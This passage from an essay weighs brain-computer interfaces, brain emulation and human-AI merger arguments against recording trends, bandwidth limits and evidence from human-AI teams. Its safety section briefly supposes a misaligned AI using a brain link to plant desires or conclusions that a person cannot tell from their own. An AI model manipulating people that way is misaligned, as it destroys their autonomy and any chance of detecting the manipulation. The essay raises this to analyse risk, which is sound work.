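All of these systems read commands for muscles. Decoding speech that a person only imagines is much less reliable. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, three people imagined whole sentences. The decoder got 14 to 33 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26 to 54 per cent wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of the participants tried. The 14 per cent came from the man whose attempted speech Card and colleagues decode almost perfectly. The decoders had at most an hour of imagined speech to learn from, so the results will probably improve. But imagined speech is already in words, and Kurzweil's link would have to reach thoughts before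 a person puts them into words.

In November, Neuralink let one participant in its speech trial give spoken-style commands to Grok, an AI agent from xAI that can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this was a prototype and that the company published no data on its speed or accuracy. The man is giving instructions to a separate system, as other people do by typing, so the headline's claim that his brain was joined to AI is accurate only in a sense.

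Engineers are also building much denser devices. In December 2025, a team led by Columbia University researchers described BISC, a chip with 65,536 electrodes, thin enough to slide between the brain and the skull. It can record from 1,024 electrodes at a time and stimulate through 16,384, and its radio link carries 100 million bits a second. The team tested it in pigs and monkeys, and surgeons have begun making short recordings in patients during operations. Nobody has yet used it to speak or type, so its numbers can't be compared with those in the table.

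### Writing to neurons

Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. To write, an electrode passes a small current, which makes the neurons around it fire. Researchers can train a decoder to read words by asking someone to say known words and recording the pattern of neural activity that goes with each. To write a word, they would have to know which pattern to create, then create it in the right neurons. But a current excites many neurons at once, including some whose fibres merely pass nearby.

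The senses are the easiest place to start, because the areas of the cortex that process them are laid out like maps. Neighbouring points on the skin, for example, mostly correspond to neighbouring points in the area for touch. In 2021, researchers in Pittsburgh added artificial touch to a robotic arm that a paralysed man controlled through an implant, and he completed tasks in about half the time. That year, a team in Spain stimulated the visual cortex of a blind woman through 96 electrodes, and she could recognise some letters. No comparable map exists for facts or ideas. A person's knowledge of Paris, for example, depends on connections that formed over that person's lifetime.

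Memory research has come a little closer. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories. They recorded the firing patterns that accompanied successful memorising, then stimulated each patient with patterns based on that patient's own. Recall improved by about a third. This is evidence that a device can help human memory, but it helped patients remember pictures they had seen and added no knowledge. The patients also had a disease that often impairs memory, and no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent.

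No one has built the robots that Kurzweil expects to enter the brain through its capillaries. The nearest thing to them may be a device from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT. In 2025 the group reported attaching cell-sized electronic devices to immune cells and injecting them into the blood of mice. The immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons when the researchers shone infrared light on them. The devices reach the brain without surgery, as Kurzweil's robots are meant to, but they don't read neurons, and each one does far less than an artificial neuron would have to do.

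### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs, Sam Altman's brain-interface company, takes its name from the merger idea. It announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). OpenAI, one of the investors, describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) and promises to collaborate on AI models for the research. It says Altman, who also runs OpenAI, is a co-founder "in a personal capacity".

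Merge wants to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres down and detect only nearby neurons, whereas ultrasound can pass through many centimetres. Ultrasound doesn't detect spikes, but an existing method uses it to track blood, which flows towards active neurons. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by Aleph, another company working on this method, explains that sound waves scatter off red blood cells, which lets the method map blood flow. Aleph has imaged the vessels of a living person's brain through the skull. But blood flow responds over seconds, while spikes take milliseconds.

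Merge hopes to get around this by adding proteins to neurons so that active neurons affect ultrasound differently. Its founders say in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that ultrasound can show details about a tenth of a millimetre across over a large part of the brain. In mouse cortex, a cube of that size holds about 80 neurons. Aleph has a coarser target. It says the physics allows a million separate points throughout the brain, which is one for every 86,000 neurons. Either resolution might be enough to recognise what kind of thing someone is thinking about, but reading individual neurons would require something extra, such as Merge's proteins.

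Most of the technology in Merge's plan isn't ready for medical use yet. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory's reporter, who introduced Altman to one of the other founders, presumes it would use gene therapy, but points out that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. A dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. The first ultrasound device might have to sit on the membrane around the brain, which would still require opening the skull.

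Bridge Neurotech, which is taking the same approach, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain by ultrasound (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Its investors evidently think the idea is worth trying, but experiments will have to show whether ultrasound can read thoughts at a useful speed.

### Ten bits a second

OpenAI's post says that Merge's devices will connect to the brain "at much higher bandwidth". Such plans assume that people think much faster than they can speak or type. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second.

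The rate at which a person processes information can be measured by how much uncertainty about a task's outcome they remove each second. An expert typist types about ten characters a second, and because English is so predictable, each character carries about one bit, so the typist's rate is about ten bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the general figure averages activities such as speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cubes. The senses take in far more. The eye has about six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each can send about 270 bits a second, so one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second.

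If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster connection between brain and computer won't make people communicate much faster. They argue that Musk's brain would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate a telephone could handle. Neuralink's own results fit the argument so far. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second, and the company's best-known fast user, Nick, passed 10 within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That is an excellent result for a paralysed man, but it is only about as fast as using a mouse by hand. Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140 words a minute, which is also the speed of ordinary conversation.

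One objection is that 10 bits a second is too low an estimate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the figure is contested, and that speech carries about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages, because faster languages carry less information per syllable. Reading runs at 28 to 45 bits a second. These estimates are higher partly because they count information differently from Shannon's one bit per letter. They are still only tens of bits a second, so they hardly help the case for a link a million times faster.

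Another reply is that Zheng and Meister's measure leaves out some of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski similarly object that the brain also controls posture, balance and dozens of muscles, which takes far more than 10 bits a second. This is a good objection to the claim about the whole brain, but it matters less for merging, because people would not join an AI to share control of their balance.

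Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits a second from the company's implant, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company obtained that figure by playing sounds to sheep and decoding the sounds from their brains. This does not disprove the limit, because it measures how much the implant can carry rather than how fast a person could think of something to send. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that a person's speed may grow more slowly than the number of electrodes.

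The most promising reply for Kurzweil is that a merger could bypass the slow stage. The two halves of the brain exchange huge amounts of information without the person choosing each item. An artificial cortex connected in the same way could do some of the perceiving and remembering before anything reached awareness. Zheng and Meister's estimate doesn't rule this out, but it does mean the benefit would have to come from connecting to very many neurons in the right places, and today's implants connect to very few.

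### From ten thousand neurons to 86 billion

How long would it take to read them all? In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording went through five decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Suppose that the best electrodes now record 10,000 neurons at once. The brain has 86 billion, 8.6 million times as many, and

log₂(8,600,000) ≈ 23 doublings,

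23 × 7.4 ≈ 170 years.

On that trend, nobody will record every neuron in a human brain until about 2196. Merging might not require that many, so the table also includes two easier targets. One is the cerebral cortex, where most abstract thought takes place. The other is 200 million neurons, which is the number of fibres joining the two halves of the brain.

| Target | Neurons | Doublings | Date at 7.4 years each | Doubling time needed for 2076 |
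|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the fibres between the halves | 200 million | 14.3 | about 2132 | 3.5 years |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 20.6 | about 2179 | 2.4 years |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 23 | about 2196 | 2.2 years |

To meet Kurzweil's date of 2045, the whole-brain figure would have to double about every ten months. Even for the easiest target, it would have to double every 16 months.

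The starting figure of 10,000 comes from laboratory animals. Starting from the thousand or so electrodes in a person's Neuralink implant would add 24 years. Microscopes, however, can record more neurons than electrodes can. In 2021, researchers at Rockefeller University used one to record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, and starting from that number would cut the whole-brain estimate to about 120 years. Their method requires a window in the skull and genetic modification to make neurons glow when active. It also reaches only the outer layers of the brain, because brain tissue scatters light.

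A fifty-year trend can speed up or slow down. Merge's ultrasound might achieve several doublings at once if its proteins work. Heat could slow progress, since every amplifier in the head warms the tissue around it. The radio link looks like a smaller problem. Cortical neurons fire a few times a second and each spike carries about two bits, so the spikes of the whole brain amount to roughly 500 billion bits a second. BISC's link is too slow for that by a factor of 5,000, but the gap between today's electrodes and the brain's 86 billion neurons is far larger.

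The curve also covers only reading. Nobody has measured a comparable trend for writing, and Kurzweil's extra neocortex would have to do both.

### What copying a brain requires

Whole brain emulation avoids many of these problems because the brain can be dead. It has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into slices about a two-thousandth of the width of a hair, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The slices have to be that thin because the fibres and synapses, the connections between neurons, are so small.
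2. **Reconstruction.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses. People then correct its mistakes, which they call proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
3. **Simulation.** A computer runs equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, using the map to determine where each signal goes.

The largest finished connectome of an adult brain belongs to a fruit fly. The FlyWire consortium published it in 2024, and it contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a computer model of the brain. They used the same simple equation for every neuron and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts also became active. Experiments on living flies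 confirmed most of the model's predictions.

It is encouraging that such a crude model works at all, but it leaves out a great deal, including hormones, learning and the differences between types of neuron. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed such a model controlling a simulated fly body. Many people took it for an uploaded fly, but something other than the mapped neurons had to coordinate the legs, because the FlyWire map stops at the neck and a real fly coordinates its legs with the nerve cord below it. There was also no sign that the simulation remembered anything the original fly had learned, and preserving such memories matters most for uploading a person.

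Nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm *C. elegans* does, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists published their wiring in 1986. In 2023, researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a synapse. An emulation therefore probably needs more than a map of connections.

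For mammals, the best data come from the MICrONS project, which in 2025 published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 84,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Imaging the tissue took about six months on a small group of electron microscopes and produced 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) of data. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare wiring with activity.

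A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If everything scaled in proportion, then

1.6 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.9 million petabytes, or 1.9 zettabytes,

½ year × 1.2 million = 600,000 years of imaging.

Finishing in fifty years would take 12,000 such groups of microscopes working non-stop. Proofreading looks even harder. The fly brain took about 33 person-years to proofread. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million person-years, and that doesn't account for human neurons being much larger and more intricate.

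These numbers are enormous, but industry is good at speeding up this kind of work. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, so scanning capacity would have to double every two and a half years to cover a human brain by 2076. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 for the worm and roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost per neuron fell by the same factor again, the total would be about $50 billion, which a rich government could pay.

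The finished copy of a brain would take up far less storage than the images needed to make it. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an upper estimate of the brain's storage of about 60 terabytes, based on about 100 trillion synapses holding about 5 bits each. That would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Those bits are hard to find because, although an electron microscope shows the size of a synapse, which is a clue to its strength, much of what determines how a neuron behaves is chemistry that the images don't show.

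Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In the earlier roadmap, from 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a simple simulation of every neuron's spikes in a human brain would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers already reach that speed. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues used one to simulate a cortex the size of a mouse's, with nearly ten million neurons. They built it from general data about mice, so it doesn't copy any particular animal. If the chemistry inside neurons matters too, the roadmap's estimate rises to 10²² operations a second or well beyond, and nobody yet knows which level of detail is enough.

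### Could AI do the remaining research quickly?

All these dates assume that people do the work at roughly the present pace. Believers in the merger scenario will say that a singularity would change this. Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI could fit the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

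Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speed-up already allows for obstacles that intelligence alone can't quickly remove, such as the time cells take to grow, missing data and laws that protect patients. He thinks clever researchers would find ways around many of them over time. For example, he argues that clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, and that trials of a treatment with a large effect need fewer patients.

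If AI made progress in brain recording ten times faster, the 170 years implied by the current trend would shrink to 17. If such AI arrived in 2035, scientists could record a whole brain by 2052, which is well within the fifty-year horizon but later than Kurzweil's forecast requires.

But the trend comes mostly from animal experiments, and a device for people must also be shown to be safe. Neuralink shows how long this can take even for a fairly simple implant. Musk founded the company in 2016, and the first patient received an implant in January 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration didn't allow a pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device, until November 2026. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for the trial is not approval of the implant. The company hasn't said how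 long the trial will last.

Some of those ten years went to engineering, which AI could shorten. The rest went to raising money, satisfying regulators and waiting to see how the implants performed in living brains. Card and colleagues had to leave an implant in for nearly two years to show that it works for that long. Neuralink had to learn from its first patient how far the threads could move. A good enough simulation of brain tissue might predict such problems, but building one would require data from living brains.

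Going from 10,000 neurons to 86 billion takes about seven tenfold increases. The rough calculation in the table assumes that each increase requires a new device, and that researchers must watch it in living people for some years before they can risk the next. It adds those years to the time needed for research that AI has made ten times faster, starting in 2035.

| Years of observation per tenfold increase | 200 million neurons | Whole brain |
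|---|---|---|
| None | 2046 | 2052 |
| 3 | 2058 | 2073 |
| 5 | 2067 | 2087 |

With no wait between devices, everything would arrive by the 2050s. With a wait of five years per device, which is short by the standards of brain surgery, recording the whole brain would take until after 2076, but a link as wide as the one between the brain's halves would still arrive by then. Companies could shorten the wait by testing several designs at once or skipping a generation, but one serious mistake could lengthen it. Regulators would also probably want stronger evidence before allowing surgery on healthy people, who have more to lose than patients who can't speak. These dates are only for reading from the brain. To learn how to write facts into it, researchers would need volunteers to report what each pattern of stimulation feels like, and people can answer only so many questions a day.

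The argument for compression is stronger for emulation. A preserved brain needs no recovery time, software could do most of the 20 million person-years of proofreading, and robots could build the microscopes. But AI couldn't learn from a dead brain how living neurons change and respond. Researchers would have to measure that first, though they could do so in animals or in small pieces of tissue that surgeons remove for other reasons. This work is slow, but many laboratories can do it at the same time.

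Still, Amodei expects technical and social difficulties to put uploading beyond the 5 to 10 years of his compressed century, even with powerful AI. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, and if powerful AI arrives soon, there would be plenty of time for uploading to follow before 2076. Merge Labs, which will have OpenAI's help with its research, said in its launch post that it thinks about its own project "in decades rather than years".

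## Would merging keep humans competitive and safe?

People who recommend merging with AI mostly recommend it as protection. In his December 2017 essay "The Merge", Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, and he thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. In his view, people could either work out how to merge with the machines or be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Musk had used the same image in 2014, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, and he repeated it in April 2025.

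The case for merging has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans at nearly every kind of thinking.
2. When two parties want different things and one is far more capable, the weaker one loses control.
3. Joining with AI removes the gap in capability.
4. So humans should merge with AI.

Most published forecasts give AI a better-than-even chance of surpassing unaided people by 2076. The way people treat other animals supports the premise about control, but losing control isn't always a disaster. A baby controls almost nothing and usually does well because its parents care about it. Musk himself said that ending up like a house cat would be "a good outcome".

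The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that nothing else would protect people equally well. Altman thought that progress towards superhuman AI "probably cannot be stopped". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that people will probably need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world. These are reasons to doubt a ban, but not reasons against building AI that stays separate from people and reliably does what they want.

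In interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), Musk argued that people communicate with computers so slowly, especially when typing with two thumbs, that an advanced AI would carry on without them. He also argued that the more separate the AI is, the more likely it is to turn on people. As a remedy, he proposed a link fast enough to make the AI a third layer of the brain, related to the cortex as the cortex is to the limbic system, which is involved in hunger and fear. Just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", a person whose AI layer solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves.

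He also argued that if everyone who wanted such a link could have one, billions of human-AI pairs would make decisions about the future together, and no single person or company could dominate the rest.

D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, predicted in an April 2026 TED talk that a colleague will get an implant first and that other people will hold out for a while, then give in, as they did with smartphones. His reason was that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

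### Can a slow brain keep up?

Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* that brain-computer interfaces would make anyone superintelligent. Implants carry risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from a device outside the body. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, and the brain has a great deal of tissue for interpreting them. People are limited by how fast they can make sense of information, so a faster supply would help little unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that do the understanding.

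A harsher objection is that a slow biological brain adds nothing to fast machinery. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon restated it in June 2026. OpenAI is one of the companies that promote merging, and Altman praised roon as "a very lateral thinker" in an interview with Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

Some arithmetic shows how much force the objection has. Suppose AI working alone finishes a task in one hour, and that in a merged pair the brain has to do a fraction *h* of the thinking. If the brain is *k* times slower than the AI, and each waits for the other, the pair needs

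(1 − *h*) + *hk* hours.

With *k* = 1,000, which is mild beside Kurzweil's ratio of ten million between digital hardware and neurons, the times are:

| Share of the thinking done by the brain | Time for the pair |
|---|---|
| 10% | 101 hours |
| 1% | 11 hours |
| 0.1% | 2 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 hour 6 minutes |

The pair stays within a tenth of the AI's speed only if the person does no more than one ten-thousandth of the thinking. A wider link doesn't change this, because the delay comes from the brain. When Tim Urban, who wrote the Wait But Why article, raised the speed gap with Musk, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". His reply is a fair defense of the claim that a link would help at all, but it gives little reason to think linked people could compete with an AI that never has to wait for a person.

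The AI could also keep working while the person thinks. This removes the delay, but the person can no longer approve each step before the AI takes it. Their role becomes something like that of a company's owner, who sets goals, looks at results and occasionally replaces the manager. An owner can have real power without thinking as fast as the staff. But setting goals requires sending very little information, so a keyboard is good enough.

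So roon's "nothing" is too strong, since slow thinking can still be valuable if it is right when fast thinking is wrong. Whether people would often be right in those cases is partly an empirical question.

### Evidence from human-AI teams

Chess players have the longest experience of teaming up with computers. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the machines cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. This result should discourage anyone who expects an implant to put them ahead of their colleagues, because once both players had the technology, it helped the weaker one more.

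Advocates of human-machine teams prefer to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which people could use any computers they liked. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in each position. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

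The advantage of human-computer teams in chess depended on programs still making mistakes that a person could spot. The best programs now rate about 800 points above the best human player. The two rating scales are only roughly comparable, but if they matched, that gap would mean odds of about 100 to 1 against the human. In top correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly every game ends in a draw, so it is hard to tell whether the person still contributes anything. The teams had an edge for perhaps fifteen or twenty years, and there is no evidence from chess that connecting the player more closely to the program would have extended it.

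Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked at many tasks besides chess in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

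The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on the people's results by 0.46 of a standard deviation. When the AI outperformed the people, adding the people made its results worse by 0.54. Two of their examples show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
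| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations of people and AI did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

Later medical experiments with chatbots fit the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave difficult cases to 50 doctors. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those with ordinary reference tools scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 by itself scored about 90 per cent. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested 1,298 members of the British public on medical scenarios (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the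 same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without one, partly because they left out important details when they described the problem.

These results weaken the merger argument. It assumes that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, but when the AI is better than the person, adding the person has so far made the results worse. Nobody has tested a person and an AI joined by a neural link, though, and a link might fix some of the failures. An AI that could read a patient's memory of the symptoms would not depend on the patient to mention them. A person who could sense how confident the AI was might overrule it less often when it was right.

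But if the AI were better in every respect, a person who always knew when to defer would always defer, and the pair would perform only as well as the AI. To add anything, the person must know something the AI doesn't. The bird photographs show that a less accurate partner can still know such things. In the long run, people are most likely to keep an advantage in knowing what they themselves want, and the safety case for merging depends heavily on that.

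### Would a link make AI safer?

Musk claims that a closely linked AI would not be an "other", so it would have no reason to turn on people. His comparison with the cortex leaves out that the cortex and the limbic system came to cooperate by evolving together in one body, where they survive or die together. An AI in a data centre can keep running after the person linked to it dies, and its developers can copy it without copying the person.

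Phoenix's comparison has the same weakness. According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a summary of his talk, he likens merging to the event about two billion years ago in which one cell took in another that became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy in complex cells. In such events, which biologists call major transitions, separate organisms stop competing and become parts of a new whole, usually because they can then reproduce only together. Human mitochondria have kept just 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for more than a thousand other mitochondrial proteins, so mitochondria can't survive outside the cell. Nothing comparable would tie an AI to a person. Phoenix, in *Why humans should merge with AI*, urges people to "eat the AI", which would make them the host cell. But in a merger with something much more capable, people could just as easily be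 the mitochondrion. Phoenix himself warns that major transitions can fail, and compares a part that forgets the whole to a cancer cell.

A link to an AI with bad goals could be more dangerous than no link. Today an AI can manipulate someone only through words or images, which the person can doubt, ignore or show to a friend. Urban noted that a device able to write to the brain would let a hacker change someone's vote or desires without their noticing. The AI at the other end could do the same. *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, still treats the security weaknesses of these devices as theoretical and says that manufacturers are designing protections early. That is reasonable for implants that move a cursor. A device that could make an AI's conclusion feel like one's own would be much harder to protect, because a person who met Musk's test of a good merger, being unable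 to tell the AI's thoughts from their own, would also be unable to detect manipulation.

Human judgement could also fade without any attack. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer control the outcome. Jan Kulveit, who helped coin the term, argues that this could happen without AI plotting or seizing power, because companies and governments gain in the short term from each step.

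There is some direct evidence that skills fade when people rely on AI. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, the decline took only months and came from using an on-screen aid, which is a much looser connection than merging.

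The examples of merging in Altman's essay also look a lot like the loss of control that merging was supposed to prevent. To show that the merge had already begun, he wrote that phones "control us", that social media feeds determine how people feel and that search engines decide what they think. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do.

One of several replies is that people could become uploads, which a fast enough computer could run a thousand or more times as fast as a brain. That would remove the slow-brain objection completely, and an upload would start out with human values. But running faster wouldn't necessarily make a mind better. Engineers could redesign an AI from scratch to suit its work, whereas an upload that changed enough to keep up might lose the values that made it worth keeping. Bostrom also worried that research on emulation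 would first produce AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without its motives. The state of brain scanning also suggests that uploads would come well after superhuman AI.

Another reply is that people need not match the AI's speed, because their values would still direct the combined system. The limbic system cannot reason as well as the cortex, yet people spend much of their lives reasoning about how to get the food, comfort and company it drives them to seek. For merging to work this way, the AI part must reliably pursue what the human part wants. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem, which is just as hard with a brain implant as without one. Solving it would make people fairly safe even without merging, whereas merging with a misaligned AI would give that AI access to the brain.

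That dilemma is a little too simple, since a link might help solve the problem. Musk pointed out that speech loses some of what a person means, and an AI that could detect someone's unease about a plan would have better information about their wishes than one that had to wait for a complaint. This is the most convincing safety argument for brain interfaces, but it only supports building devices that read from the brain, not ones that write to it. Altman seems to have moved in the same direction. In "The Gentle Singularity" he puts solving the alignment problem first, followed by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He describes merging as a slow process that "at least some people" will probably choose.

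Musk's political argument relies on numbers, and large numbers also work against it. Suppose a billion people had superhuman abilities, and each had only a one in a billion chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them would try in a given year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63 per cent.

Musk would answer that the others could stop that person. That depends on whether defending is easier than attacking, which may not be true of engineered viruses, for example. Their links also wouldn't constrain AI systems that had no human partner. On the day Altman's essay appeared, Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the Merge* that the essay assumes the machines "will want to bring us with them".

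Timing is the most serious problem. Musk said that people should not develop digital superintelligence too far ahead of a merged interface. But even if AI made brain research ten times faster from 2035, a brain-computer link with as much bandwidth as the connection between the brain's halves would not arrive before about 2046. On that schedule, people would need AI's help to build the interface meant to protect them. They would have to live safely alongside powerful AI for at least a decade before they had that interface, and whatever kept them safe until then might keep working afterward.

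### Would people choose it?

Phoenix's prediction could come true even if merging is unsafe or unwise, because competition can lead people to adopt something that leaves them all worse off. If one lawyer in a firm gets an implant and wins more cases, the others have a reason to follow. Once they all have one, they have all had brain surgery without gaining an advantage over each other. But the prediction does require an implant to be enough better than an AI on a phone to justify surgery. It also overlooks that if AI surpasses people at most work, the lawyer's main rival is an AI working alone, and an employer who wants speed has little reason to pay for a slower human as well.

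Most Americans don't want such an implant so far. For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021 about a chip that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Its widespread use would be bad for society according to 56 per cent and good according to 13 per cent, and 78 per cent would not want the chip themselves. When the purpose was to restore movement to paralysed people, 77 per cent were in favour. Resistance might soften if the chip needed no surgery, which is what Merge Labs hopes to achieve, since 53 per cent said this would make it more acceptable. About six in ten thought people would feel pressure to get a chip if it became common, so many who dislike the idea also find Phoenix's mechanism believable. However, the survey is five years old and was about a product that nobody could buy.

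Some of the people building the technology are enthusiasts. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in January 2026 that Musk planned to increase production of Neuralink's implants so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent AI. Olson also wrote that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence programme, wanted to put off having children until such devices were available.

Armed forces may have stronger reasons than office workers to adopt brain interfaces. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, says countries could use them to control swarms of drones "at the speed of thought". It also warns that China has no privacy or security rules specific to neural data that would slow its developers. A pilot who steers drones by thought is still using a tool rather than merging with AI, but military money could pay for research that a consumer market wouldn't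 support.

Even people who wanted to merge might not be able to. Torres expects billionaires to leave everyone else behind, and cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who argues that billionaires see uploading as the ultimate escape from a world they are damaging. This prediction is overconfident, because companies have usually made more money by selling technology to billions of people than by keeping it for themselves, and both Musk and Altman say they want wide access. Torres also asks who would own the computers that run digital minds, which is a stronger concern because it applies even if everyone can afford to merge. A person whose memory ran partly on a company's servers would depend on that company's prices, software updates and survival.

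People with implants much simpler than those merging would require have already lost their manufacturer's support. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022) that the American company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants after running into financial trouble. More than 350 blind people had received one, and some could no longer get a failing device repaired.

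Torres also argues that uploads would be so different from biological people that they would count as a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly concludes that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of humanity. This objection applies mainly to uploading, since someone with an implant would still be human by any ordinary standard. It is a serious objection there, because uploading cannot keep humans competitive if uploads are not human. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that merging might kill the person who tries it. For anyone who takes that possibility seriously, no gain in performance could outweigh it.

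People might be more willing if the law protected them, but the existing protection is patchy. CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data* explains that HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, covers information collected in a clinical setting, so it usually doesn't cover data from consumer devices. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana have passed their own laws on neural data. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that legislators in other states introduced more bills in 2026, most of which would leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, while bills in Illinois and Vermont would let individuals sue. Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

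These rules mainly cover the data companies may collect from the brain. Kurzweil's link and Musk's third layer would also send information into it, and a customer would want to know whether the company could legally use that channel for advertising.

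## Would the merged being still be the same person?

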